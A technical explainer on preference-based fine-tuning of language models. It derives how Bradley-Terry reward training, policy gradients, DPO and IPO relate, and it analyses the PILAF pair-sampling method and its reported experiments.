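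The scale of the scores matters relative to β when the penalty is part of the reward, as in RLOO. According to Lambert, GRPO usually adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, and many developers of reasoning models now leave it out. When the penalty is separate, doubling every score also doubles the group's standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The trade-off between reward and KL divergence therefore does not depend on the scale that the reward model learned.

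### Why an accurate reward model can give slow progress

The pairwise policy gradient depends on the size of each reward gap as well as its sign. If the responses the policy produces all get nearly the same score, the gradient is small even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which measures only whether the rankings are right.

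Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through the reward variance, the variance of r(y) when the policy generates y. It has a pairwise form of its own:

Var[r(y)] = ½ E[(r(a) − r(b))²].

The connection with the gradient follows from the covariance. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

‖∇_θ E[r(y)]‖ ≤ √Var[r(y)] · √E[‖s(y)‖²].

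Razin and colleagues prove that a gradient that starts small also grows slowly, because the higher derivatives are small as well. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time 10 times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast.

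The variance also depends on the policy. In the two-response example, the variance and the gradient both fall from 0.25 when p = 0.5 to 0.0099 when p = 0.01. The same reward model can therefore work well for one language model and be nearly useless for another that rarely produces the good response.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model using RLOO. ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing any ranking. They normalised all the scores to a common scale, so a change of units cannot explain the results.

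The compressed model was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of 0.111, and training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. The model trained entirely on the policy's own responses had a variance of 0.630 and ranked only 66 per cent of such responses correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on some of the imperfect models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.256. Across the six models, the increase in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because there were only six models and one of them was built to be accurate and slow.

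A reward model needs accuracy as well as high variance. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell, as the policy began to exploit their errors. In another experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the increase in true reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

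The theorems assume exact gradients of the ordinary objective, so they do not cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division enlarges the update when the scores are close together, which should remove part of the slowdown. But it also enlarges the reward model's errors by the same factor, and when the true gaps are small, those errors may determine which response is treated as better.

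## Comparing the two gradients term by term

Both gradients are averages over pairs of responses, where each pair contributes a number times the difference between two gradient vectors. They have little else in common in the ordinary pipeline, where the reward model and the policy are separate networks. The table shows the direction each update moves the parameters.

| | Bradley-Terry loss | Policy gradient |
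|---|---|---|
| Parameters | φ, the reward model's | θ, the policy's |
| Quantity differentiated | Scores, r_φ(a) − r_φ(b) | Log-probabilities, log π_θ(a) − log π_θ(b) |
| Source of the pairs | The pair distribution μ, usually before training | The current policy, afresh at each step |
| Weight on each pair | σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr_φ), after averaging over labels | ½(r̃(a) − r̃(b)) |
| Zero when | Predicted preferences match the true ones | The adjusted reward r̃ is the same for every response |

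The weight in the reward model's gradient is the model's error, so it always lies between −1 and 1 and shrinks as the model improves. The weight in the policy gradient is the difference between the rewards that the reward model assigns to the two responses. These rewards are treated as correct, and the difference has no upper limit. The policy gradient is zero when the policy always produces the same response, even if that response is bad.

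The two gradients are also taken with respect to different parameters, so they cannot be equal even when they have the same form. Their directions can be compared only if a single network serves as both the reward model and the policy.

### The policy as its own reward model

The penalised objective J has zero gradient when r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every response. Solving for π gives

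π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r instead gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from every reward gap. Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, namely

r_θ(y) = β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)),

which is called its implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues also proved the converse: under mild assumptions, every reward function has this form for some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO puts r_θ in the place of r_φ in the Bradley-Terry loss and trains θ on preference records.

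The reference policy is fixed, so ∇_θ r_θ(y) = β s(y), where s(y) is the score function. The gradient for one record becomes

−β (1 − σ(Δ)) (s(y_w) − s(y_l)), with Δ = r_θ(y_w) − r_θ(y_l).

The difference of score functions also appears in the policy gradient, but the two updates stop for different reasons. In reinforcement learning, a response that becomes rare also drops out of the samples, so the policy gradient stops pushing it down. The preference loss trains on stored comparisons, so it keeps pushing a rejected response down, however unlikely the response has become, unless the error weight stops it. This probably explains why Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without the error weight could make the language model degenerate. GRPO works without such a weight, and the form that Li and colleagues derived counts all the pairs in a group equally.

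### Two errors multiplying the same vector

Now let J use the true reward r* instead of r_φ, as developers would if they knew it. The penalty term β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the implicit reward itself, so the adjusted reward r̃ is simply r* − r_θ. Putting this into the two-sample identity, and writing s as ∇_θ r_θ/β, gives

∇_θ J = (1/2β) E[(Δr* − Δr_θ)(∇_θ r_θ(a) − ∇_θ r_θ(b))], with a and b drawn from π_θ.

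Feng and colleagues prove this as a lemma and set it beside the population gradient of the preference loss, which for the same network is

−∇_θ L = E[(σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr_θ))(∇_θ r_θ(a) − ∇_θ r_θ(b))], with a and b drawn from μ.

The policy gradient uses the error in the reward gap, and the preference gradient uses the error in the preference probability. Both errors are zero when the implicit reward gap is right, and they always have the same sign.

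The two expressions also average over different pairs. To remove that difference, let the current policy draw both responses, and hold the samples fixed while differentiating. Only the sigmoid then separates the gradients. Near zero, σ(z) is about ½ + z/4, so when both gaps are small the preference error is about a quarter of the reward error, and

−∇_θ L ≈ (β/2) ∇_θ J.

The earlier prompt with two responses, scored 2.0 and 1.0, shows how good the approximation is. When the policy and the reference both produce each response half the time, ∇_θ J is 0.25. The approximation predicts a preference gradient of 0.125β, and the exact value is 0.116β. Larger gaps give worse results:

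| True gap Δr* | Implicit gap Δr_θ | A quarter of the reward error | Preference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.482 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.011 |

The sigmoid is nearly flat at large gaps, so the preference gradient is almost the same whether a response is better by 4 or by 10. In the last row, the policy is nearly right, but both gaps are large, and the preference error is about a twentieth of what the approximation predicts. A small error is therefore not enough to make the approximation accurate. Feng and colleagues can compensate for this case by sampling the pairs differently, as the next section explains.

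### An exact identity at the reference policy

DPO normally starts with π_θ equal to π_ref. Every implicit reward is then zero, and every record has an error weight of one half. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a labeller prefers a to b. For on-policy pairs the preference gradient is

−∇_θ L = β E[(P(a, b) − ½)(s(a) − s(b))].

This turns out to be a policy gradient for a different objective. Let W be the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, meaning the average of P(a, b) when a comes from the policy and b from the copy. W equals one half at this moment, but its gradient is generally not zero, because changing θ changes only the first player. By the log-derivative identity,

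∇_θ W = E[P(a, b) s(a)].

In the preference gradient, the terms with ½ average to zero because the score function does. For the remaining term in s(b), exchange the names of a and b and use P(b, a) = 1 − P(a, b). It then becomes a second copy of E[P(a, b) s(a)], so

−∇_θ L = 2β ∇_θ W.

This holds for gaps of any size, whether or not the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The gradient of the KL penalty is zero at the reference policy, so subtracting the penalty from W would not change W's gradient there.

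The result isn't special to DPO either. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes a family of losses f(Δ), where Δ is the implicit reward gap and f is a convex function. DPO has f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), and a method called identity preference optimisation (IPO) has f(z) = (z − 0.5)². At the reference policy every gap is zero, so f affects the gradient only through its slope there, and

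−∇_θ L = −4β f′(0) ∇_θ W.

The shape of the loss therefore does not affect the direction of the first step. *TabRSI* (Long, Afonja et al., 2026) makes a similar point about its method for generating synthetic data tables. The method takes a high-ranked and a low-ranked group of records and averages the implicit rewards within each group before applying the loss, whereas DPO applies the loss to each pair. The two gradients have the same direction at the start, but their directions differ once the reward gaps vary from pair to pair. Each time developers reset the reference policy to the current one, training returns to this starting point.

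### Five responses and a disagreement about one of them

Since the win rate and the expected reward are different objectives, their gradients can disagree about whether to make a response more likely. Suppose a prompt has five possible responses with true rewards 10, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The policy and the reference produce each one a fifth of the time, and β = 1. We differentiate with respect to the logits, the five numbers that the softmax converts into probabilities. For a response with probability π(y), the policy gradient's entry is

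π(y) × (its reward − the average reward),

and the entry for on-policy preference pairs is

2βπ(y) × (its average win rate − ½).

| Response | True reward | Average win rate | Policy gradient | Negative loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.900 | 1.56 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.539 | −0.24 | 0.015 |
| 3, 4 and 5 (each) | 0 | 0.354 | −0.44 | −0.058 |

The policy gradient lowers the second response because its reward of 1 is below the average of 2.2, almost all of which is due to the first response. The preference gradient raises it because it wins more often than it loses on balance, and a loss counts the same whatever its margin. The second response nearly always loses to the first, which puts it 0.50 below an even chance, but it beats each of the other three with probability 0.73, which puts it 0.23 above an even chance each time, or 0.69 in total.

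Overall, the two gradients are still only 14 degrees apart, and both mainly raise the first response. A small step along either one therefore increases the expected reward.

When every logit is free, both gradients also vanish at the same policy, the one proportional to exp(r*), which produces the first response 99.97 per cent of the time and the second about 0.01 per cent. To reach this policy, preference training must first raise the second response's probability and later reduce it almost to zero. More generally, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the optimal RLHF policy is also a stationary point of DPO with on-policy pairs. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that, for the same comparisons, fitting a reward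 and fitting a policy with DPO are equivalent as exact optimisation problems over matching classes. It adds that approximate implementations need not pass through the same intermediate models.

The shared destination depends on a policy flexible enough to match r*. Suppose instead that only the second response's logit can change. The two gradients are then −0.24 and +0.015, which point in opposite directions, and the policies end up in different places:

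| | Probability of response 2 | Value of J |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 2.20 |
| After maximising J | 5.3% | 2.33 |
| After DPO with on-policy pairs | 23.3% | 2.15 |

DPO leaves J lower than it was before training. With one free logit, the other four responses must share one implicit reward, so the policy cannot fit all the preferences. Minimizing the preference loss gives the right average win rate, whereas maximizing J gives the right average reward. A language model has billions of parameters but shares them across all its prompts and responses, so a similar compromise seems likely, though it is harder to say how large it is in practice.

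The DPO loss depends only on ratios between the probabilities of responses that labellers compared. If no stored pair includes the fifth response, the policy can move nearly all its probability there and scale the other four down by the same factor without changing the loss. Calandriello and colleagues note that DPO on fixed data has infinitely many solutions in such cases. J has only one solution because the reward and the KL penalty both apply to any response the policy produces.

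### A squared loss on on-policy pairs

After the first step, DPO's identity with the win-rate gradient fails because the implicit gap sits inside a sigmoid. IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids the sigmoid. Its loss for one record is

(log[π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β))².

This loss is lowest when the policy has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's by a finite target amount. Any further increase raises the loss, whereas the DPO loss for a single record keeps falling as the gap grows.

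Differentiating the square gives a weight that is linear in the gap. With the samples held fixed, averaging over the label leaves

−∇_θ L_IPO = (2/β) E[(P(a, b) − ½ − Δr_θ)(s(a) − s(b))].

For on-policy pairs, the part with P(a, b) − ½ averages to 2∇_θ W, as before. By the two-sample identity, the part with Δr_θ averages to 2β times the gradient of the KL divergence. Therefore

−∇_θ L_IPO = (4/β) [∇_θ W − β ∇_θ KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)].

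The bracketed term is the policy gradient of the regularised win rate, which is W minus the KL penalty. This holds at every policy, provided the opponent in W is a frozen copy of that policy.

Calandriello and colleagues reached the same result through a longer derivation. They showed that IPO with on-policy pairs has the same expected update as self-play, in which a policy improves by gradient ascent against a copy of itself. Their constant is 2/β instead of 4/β because their proof counts each pair in only one order, while their loss counts both the case where a wins and the case where b wins. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* uses a scaling that would make the constant 4β. These differences don't affect the direction of the update, and changing the learning rate compensates for them.

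*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives a form of the IPO loss that makes the comparison with ordinary RLHF easy to see. It treats IPO as a regression of the log-ratio gap on the difference between the two responses' win rates. If w(y) is the average win rate of y against the policy, the weight on a pair becomes proportional to

Δw − Δr_θ,

where the policy gradient of J has Δr* − Δr_θ. So IPO on on-policy pairs is the ordinary penalised policy gradient with the win rate in the place of the reward.

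Gradient estimates with the same expected value can still differ in variance. The usual policy-gradient estimate updates only one response in the pair, while IPO updates both. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which using both lowers the variance. This condition is stricter than necessary if the aim is only to avoid raising the variance, because the two-response estimate is the average of two identically distributed one-response estimates, and such an average never has higher variance than either of them.

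Because a win rate cannot exceed 1, replacing the reward with it limits how strongly the policy can favour the best response at a given β. In the five-response example with β = 1, IPO with on-policy pairs settles at a policy that produces the best response only 29 per cent of the time, against 99.97 per cent for DPO. A smaller β would raise IPO's figure. The first IPO step also raises the probability of the second response, since it has the same direction as the first DPO step at the reference policy.

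IPO's solution stays simple even when no single reward fits the preferences. For pairs from a fixed distribution, the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(w/β), where w is now the win rate against that distribution. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that DPO's optimum generally has no such formula, only a condition that the solution must satisfy. The two methods can give different policies even with only two responses. Suppose labellers prefer the first response 73 per cent of the time, β = 1 and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability. DPO with on-policy pairs then makes the policy produce the first response 73 per cent of the time, while IPO makes it do so 56 per cent of the time. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses the solutions coincide only when preferences are evenly split.

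They also compared the methods on a summarisation task, training a policy of 770 million parameters on fresh pairs that a preference model labelled. As judge, Google's PaLM 2 preferred IPO's summaries to DPO's 61 per cent of the time and to those of an ordinary regularised policy gradient 79 per cent of the time. The second figure is hard to interpret because the policy-gradient baseline used a reward model instead of a preference model, and because the team picked the other methods' settings and stopping points by how well they did against that fixed baseline. The first comparison is fairer, though it covers only one task and one small model.

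The same paper also reports that IPO and DPO behaved very similarly when β was small, and that IPO's score fell much faster than DPO's as β grew. This fits the algebra well, because a small β keeps the implicit gaps near zero until the policy has moved a long way, so both methods stay close to the win-rate gradient for much of training.

### When preference training is a policy gradient

People sometimes say that preference training simply is policy gradient. For that to be true, the policy must serve as its own reward model, it must draw both responses independently, and the calculation must hold those samples fixed. What the preference gradient then equals depends on the loss and on how far the policy has moved:

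| Loss | Policy | Negative loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Anywhere, if all true and implicit gaps are small | About β/2 times the gradient of J with the true reward |
| DPO | Equal to the reference | Exactly 2β times the gradient of the win rate |
| IPO | Anywhere | Exactly 4/β times the gradient of the regularised win rate |

Only the DPO row for small gaps involves the expected reward, and it is an approximation.

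Ordinary DPO trains on stored pairs rather than fresh generations, which Lambert calls a core difference from reinforcement learning methods. In the textbook version, the reference policy generates the stored pairs, and training starts from that same policy. The pairs are therefore on-policy for the first step only, and the expected first update is a true policy gradient for the win rate. After that update, the policy no longer matches the one that generated the pairs. If the pairs come from a public dataset written by other models, they are off-policy from the start. Rafailov and colleagues reduce this mismatch by first fine-tuning the reference policy on the dataset's preferred responses.

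Later in training, a lower DPO loss does not reliably mean a higher win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) plots the two against each other for many policies in a simulated setting and finds pairs in which the policy with the lower loss also has the lower win rate. The loss measures how well the policy's implicit rewards predict labels. A policy can predict labels better by correcting the relative probabilities of two responses it seldom produces, which does little to improve its output.

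Even full agreement with r* may not give developers what they want, because r* is the reward that explains the comparisons and need not be the quantity they care about. *Learning from Failures* (2026) works this out for tasks where each attempt either succeeds or fails and each training pair contains one success and one failure. Let Q be an action's chance of success. If one of two actions succeeded and the other failed, the odds that it was a and not b are

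[Q(a)/(1 − Q(a))] / [Q(b)/(1 − Q(b))].

This is a Bradley-Terry model with r* = log(Q/(1 − Q)). Success rates of 50, 90 and 99 per cent become rewards of 0, 2.20 and 4.60. In DPO, improving from 90 to 99 per cent therefore raises the reward slightly more than improving from 50 to 90, although it adds less than a quarter as many successes. The actions keep the same order, but DPO does not converge to the policy with the most successes for a given KL divergence.

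*Learning from Failures* also shows that DPO can improve on the original policy and still do worse than fine-tuning only on successful attempts. If a policy chooses equally often between two actions with success chances of 90 and 50 per cent, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on the successes raises this to 75.7 per cent. DPO raises it to 86 per cent with β = 1 but only 72.2 per cent with β = 10. When a program can check each attempt, a policy gradient on the success rate avoids the distortion, because its weight on each pair is the actual difference in outcome.

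## Choosing response pairs so that the two gradients agree

With on-policy pairs and one network as both policy and reward model, only the sigmoid separates the preference gradient from the policy gradient. For small errors, it multiplies the reward error by its own slope at the predicted gap:

σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr_θ) ≈ σ′(Δr_θ) · (Δr* − Δr_θ).

The slope is greatest at a gap of zero, so a pair with a predicted gap of 4 gets only about a fourteenth of the weight it should have relative to a predicted tie. More accurate predictions don't fix this, because the slope depends on the size of the predicted gap, not its error.

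Feng and colleagues correct the distortion by changing which pairs the labellers see, a method they call PILAF (Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback). If a pair counts a fourteenth as much as it should, developers can show labellers pairs like it 14 times as often.

### Mixing ordinary and tilted pairs

The sampler uses two altered versions of the current policy:

π⁺(y) = π_θ(y) exp(r_θ(y)) / Z⁺ and π⁻(y) = π_θ(y) exp(−r_θ(y)) / Z⁻,

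where r_θ is the implicit reward and the normalisers Z⁺ and Z⁻ make the probabilities add up to one. Responses with a high implicit reward are more common under π⁺, and those with a low one are more common under π⁻. For each prompt, with probability Z⁺Z⁻/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻), developers draw a from π⁺ and b from π⁻. Otherwise they draw both from π_θ.

Adding the two cases gives the pair distribution. The normalisers of the tilted pair cancel against the mixing probability, which leaves

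μ(a, b) = π_θ(a) π_θ(b) · [1 + exp(Δr_θ)] / (1 + Z⁺Z⁻).

The order of the responses doesn't affect the gradient, so we can average this over both orders. The bracket becomes half of 2 + exp(Δr_θ) + exp(−Δr_θ), which factors into [1 + exp(Δr_θ)][1 + exp(−Δr_θ)]. That product is exactly 1/σ′(Δr_θ). Therefore

μ̄(a, b) = π_θ(a) π_θ(b) / [2(1 + Z⁺Z⁻) σ′(Δr_θ)].

Each pair appears more often by exactly the factor that the sigmoid takes away.

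### The theorem and its error term

One unwanted factor remains, 1 + Z⁺Z⁻, which varies from prompt to prompt. To cancel it, Feng and colleagues weight each prompt's loss by (1 + Z⁺Z⁻)/Z̄, where Z̄ is the average of 1 + Z⁺Z⁻ over prompts. The population gradient of the preference loss is then

∇_θ L = −(1/2Z̄) E[ (σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr_θ))/σ′(Δr_θ) · (∇_θ r_θ(a) − ∇_θ r_θ(b)) ],

with a and b drawn independently from π_θ. (The differentiation holds the sampler fixed, although it depends on θ.) By Taylor's theorem, the fraction equals Δr* − Δr_θ plus a remainder proportional to the square of that error. The first part is the weight in the policy gradient, so

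∇_θ L = −(β/Z̄) ∇_θ J + T₂,

where J uses the true reward and T₂ collects the remainders. If R is the largest absolute value that either reward can take and G is the greatest length of ∇_θ r_θ, then

‖T₂‖ ≤ 0.1(1 + e^(2R)) · (G/Z̄) · E[(Δr* − Δr_θ)²].

Halving every reward error quarters this bound but only halves the policy gradient's weights, so the two directions tend to agree more closely as the implicit reward improves. The exponential arises because the sampler divides by the slope. Two rewards between −R and R can differ by as much as 2R, and 1/σ′(2R) is roughly e^(2R). The factor 0.1(1 + e^(2R)) is 0.84 for R = 1 but about 2,200 for R = 5.

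The next table shows how well the correction works for individual pairs. The target is the reward error. The on-policy column multiplies the preference error by 4, so that it would match the target if all gaps were small.

| True gap | Predicted gap | Target | On-policy pairs | PILAF's exact sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
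| 2 | 6 | −4 | −0.47 | −47 |

The first two rows are the cases the method was designed for. In the third, the predicted gap is zero, so resampling changes nothing. The last row shows the risk of using an exponential, because the sampler draws a pair with a predicted gap of 6 about 100 times as often as an equally probable pair with no predicted gap. If the prediction is badly wrong, the correction is 12 times too large.

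At the reference policy every implicit reward is zero, so π⁺, π⁻ and π_θ are all the same distribution. PILAF's first step is therefore the win-rate step of ordinary on-policy DPO. In the earlier example with true rewards of 10, 1, 0, 0 and 0, this step raises the probability of the second response, which the policy gradient would lower. This is consistent with the theorem, because T₂ is large when the reward errors are large.

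Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, restate the theorem in terms of the objective. They warn that with large rewards or a poor fit, the error term can slow convergence or make training diverge. In an experiment with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, they multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 or 4. As the scale grew, online DPO fell further behind a method that fits the implicit reward gaps to the true reward gaps by least squares. On the same pairs, that method has the expected gradient of J, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the sigmoid. The experiment doesn't test PILAF's correction, because the team drew ordinary on-policy pairs.

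### Why show labellers pairs with predictable answers?

Statistically, PILAF looks perverse, since it asks for more of the wide-gap pairs whose labels carry little information.

Feng and colleagues justify the sampler by showing that, when the predicted gaps are close to the true ones, its factor 1/σ′ cancels the label variance in Σ, the matrix that measures how precisely the data determine the parameters. Σ is then proportional to the curvature of J at the best policy, so the estimate is most precise in the directions where an error would reduce J the most. For n records and d parameters, they bound the shortfall in J by a constant times d/n, with high probability in large samples.

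The result is weaker than the word "optimal" in the paper's title suggests, because it is an upper bound for one sampler, with no proof that every other sampler does worse. It also assumes that some setting of θ reproduces r* exactly. The last step of the proof replaces the policy that generated the pairs with the best policy, which is reasonable only when the two are close.

### The practical algorithm

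Nobody can compute Z⁺ and Z⁻ for a language model, since each is a sum over all possible responses. Feng and colleagues set both to 1, which turns the mixing probability into a fair coin. They also build the tilted responses one token at a time. Because r_θ is β log(π_θ/π_ref), the distribution π⁺ is proportional to π_θ^(1+β) π_ref^(−β), and raising probabilities to powers amounts to adding multiples of logits. With h_θ and h_ref for the two models' logits at the next token, the procedure for each prompt is:

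1. Flip a fair coin.
2. On heads, generate both responses from π_θ.
3. On tails, generate one response with logits (1 + β)h_θ − βh_ref and the other with (1 − β)h_θ + βh_ref.
4. Ask a labeller which response is better, and train on the record with the ordinary DPO loss.

At β = 0.1, the tilted logits are 1.1h_θ − 0.1h_ref and 0.9h_θ + 0.1h_ref. The first moves slightly beyond the policy, away from the reference, and the second moves slightly back towards the reference. Generating a tilted response requires running both models, so a tilted pair takes four generation passes and an ordinary pair takes two, for an average of three across both kinds. The number of labels is the same, and there are no new hyperparameters to tune.

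The theorem's guarantee no longer holds with these shortcuts. The fair coin draws too few tilted pairs, because Z⁺Z⁻ is never below 1 and the correct probability is therefore never below one half. The paper justifies the fair coin on the grounds that a small β keeps exp(r_θ) near 1. But the average implicit reward equals β times the KL divergence, and in the main experiment the PILAF policy ended with a divergence of 25 at β = 0.1. The average implicit reward was therefore 2.5, which makes Z⁺ 12 or more for a typical prompt. The mixing probability depends on the product Z⁺Z⁻, which is large when implicit rewards vary widely between responses. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the product is e and tilted pairs should be drawn 73 per cent of the time. With a fair coin, pairs with a gap of 4 are then 8 times as common as ties, when they should be 14 times as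 common.

The practical version also drops the prompt weights, so even with an exact sampler, prompts whose implicit rewards vary widely would count for less than they do in J. It normalises at each token instead of over whole responses, which is not equivalent, and the experiments also cut off unlikely tokens during generation. All of these differences change the main term of the gradient, so the practical version does not guarantee that the mismatch vanishes as the implicit reward improves, which was the purpose of the exact scheme.

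### Experiments with simulated labels

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with β = 0.1 on prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's preferred responses to make the reference policy. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model replaced human labellers, and its scores also served as the true reward in the evaluation.

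The PILAF paper compares its sampler with three other ways to form pairs. The first is ordinary on-policy sampling. The second, "best and worst of 8", generates eight responses and pairs those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. The third pairs a response from the policy with one from the reference, but it also adds a term to the loss, so it doesn't test the sampler alone.

In the iterative setting, the team generated and labelled a full set of pairs before each round of training, and compared the methods in the second round. In the online setting, they collected new pairs at every step. They then repeated the online test starting from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset.

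| Setting | Pairs | Reward | KL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | On-policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| | Best and worst of 8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| | Policy against reference | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |
| Online | On-policy | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| | Best and worst of 8 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| | Policy against reference | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
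| | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |
| Online, overfitted start | On-policy | −3.95 | 39.85 | −7.93 |
| | Best and worst of 8 | −4.49 | 27.90 | −7.28 |
| | Policy against reference | −6.00 | 18.20 | −7.82 |
| | PILAF | −3.54 | 26.45 | −6.19 |

(The paper prints −8.96 for the online policy-against-reference run, but its reward minus 0.1 times its KL divergence is −8.07.)

PILAF has the highest reward and the highest J in all three settings. Most of its lead in J over on-policy pairs comes from staying closer to the reference policy. In the online runs, its J is 0.69 higher, and reward accounts for only 0.08 of that. From the overfitted start, on-policy sampling drifted quickly away from the reference while its reward gains slowed. PILAF's divergence fluctuated early and then settled much lower. The team hypothesizes that the tilted responses helped the policy escape a poor region.

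The paper also reports savings of over 40 per cent in annotation and computing costs for the iterative setting, because PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training. This does save training time, but it doesn't show that PILAF needs fewer labels. The team had labelled every pair before the round began and trained on the set twice, so the run had used every label once by the halfway point. Generating each pair also takes 50 per cent more computation.

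It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from cancelling the sigmoid's slope. Shi, Song and colleagues considered PILAF so close to on-policy sampling at β = 0.1 that they used on-policy pairs in its place. The two methods are close for a single token, but small changes to each token's probability add up over hundreds of tokens, so their responses can still differ a good deal. The best-and-worst baseline, which favours wide gaps but doesn't aim for exact cancellation, came second in both online settings, so some of PILAF's advantage may come from more varied pairs. The tables also give single figures with no error bars.

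The simulated labels also favour the theory, because the team generated them under the Bradley-Terry model from the single score that the Skywork model gives each response. Human labellers, by contrast, make careless errors, which are most harmful on the wide-gap pairs that PILAF tends to choose. Feng and colleagues suggest testing human labels and larger models next.

### Weak policies and preferences without a single reward

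If no setting of θ can match all the true gaps, the reward errors never reach zero, and T₂ might not either. Shi, Song and colleagues prove that in such cases online DPO with PILAF's sampler can end with a lower J than ordinary RLHF with an accurate reward model.

For example, in the earlier case with one free logit, PILAF's exact sampler leaves the second response's probability at 23.3 per cent, just as on-policy pairs did, although J is highest when that probability is 5.3 per cent. Every pair that affects the free logit has the same predicted gap, so making wide gaps more common multiplies the frequency of all those pairs by the same factor and does not change the balance among them.

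When preferences don't come from a single reward, the sampler also changes the solution. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives cases for IPO in which the labellers' majority preferences form a consistent ranking, yet the choice of sampler can put the best response in any position except last. The paper also studies training loops in which each policy generates the next round's pairs. With aggressive updates and mostly on-policy sampling, these loops can oscillate when preferences are cyclic, or collapse onto a few responses when preferences are strongly ordered. The theorems assume two independent draws from one distribution, so they don't cover PILAF's tilted pairs. But PILAF also feeds the current policy back into the data, and labels simulated from a single reward could not have revealed oscillation caused by cyclic preferences.

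### Extending PILAF to a separate reward model

For a separate reward model r_φ, Feng and colleagues extend the exact sampler by tilting the policy with exp(r_φ) and exp(−r_φ). To carry the theorem over, they assume that reinforcement learning always finds the exact optimum for the current reward model, so that the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r_φ/β). Then φ determines the policy, J becomes a function of φ, and

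∇_φ L = −C′ ∇_φ J + T₂

for some positive constant C′. Both gradients here are with respect to φ. The result describes how improving the reward model would improve a perfectly retrained policy, and doesn't concern the θ-gradient that reinforcement learning actually follows.

The assumption also matters in practice. Shi, Song and colleagues point out that mixing logits works for a separate reward model only when that model provides token-level rewards, which most don't. In their practical proposal, Feng and colleagues mix the policy's logits with the reference's, as before, which tilts the sampler by the policy's implicit reward instead of by r_φ. These two rewards agree only if the policy is optimal. Suppose two responses have a reward gap of 1, β = 0.1 and the reference produces each half the time. The optimal policy would produce the better one more than 99.99 per cent of the time. If training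 stops at 90 per cent, the implicit gap is only 0.22, so the sampler tilts by about a fifth of the right amount. Feng and colleagues test PILAF only with DPO.

### Other ways to choose pairs

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) had already proposed a very similar mixture in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*. They bound the largest difference between the implicit and true gaps after T steps, assuming that every response has its own logit, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the gradient is exact. The bound is 0.588^T with uniformly sampled pairs and 0.611^(2^T − 1) with a mixture of uniform pairs and pairs tilted by the implicit reward. After five steps, the bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002. When the sampler cancels the slope, the main part of the error shrinks at the same rate for every pair. A single step size can then remove that part entirely, leaving only a remainder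 on the order of the squared error.

That speed depends on exact gradients. With noisy gradients, they guarantee only that the error falls to a small multiple of the noise, and the version that uses implicit rewards must also reject some pairs with predicted gaps above 1. In tests on language models, their practical sampler reached a win rate of 80.7 per cent against the reference on a safety dataset, compared with 78.3 for on-policy pairs and 73.3 for pairs from the reference policy. On a second dataset the figures were 84.4, 83.5 and 79.0. Only the improvement over reference-policy pairs is clear, because the lead over on-policy pairs on the second dataset is smaller than the variation between runs. The reward model that supplied the labels also judged the results. Feng and colleagues left this sampler out of their comparison because it has more settings to tune.

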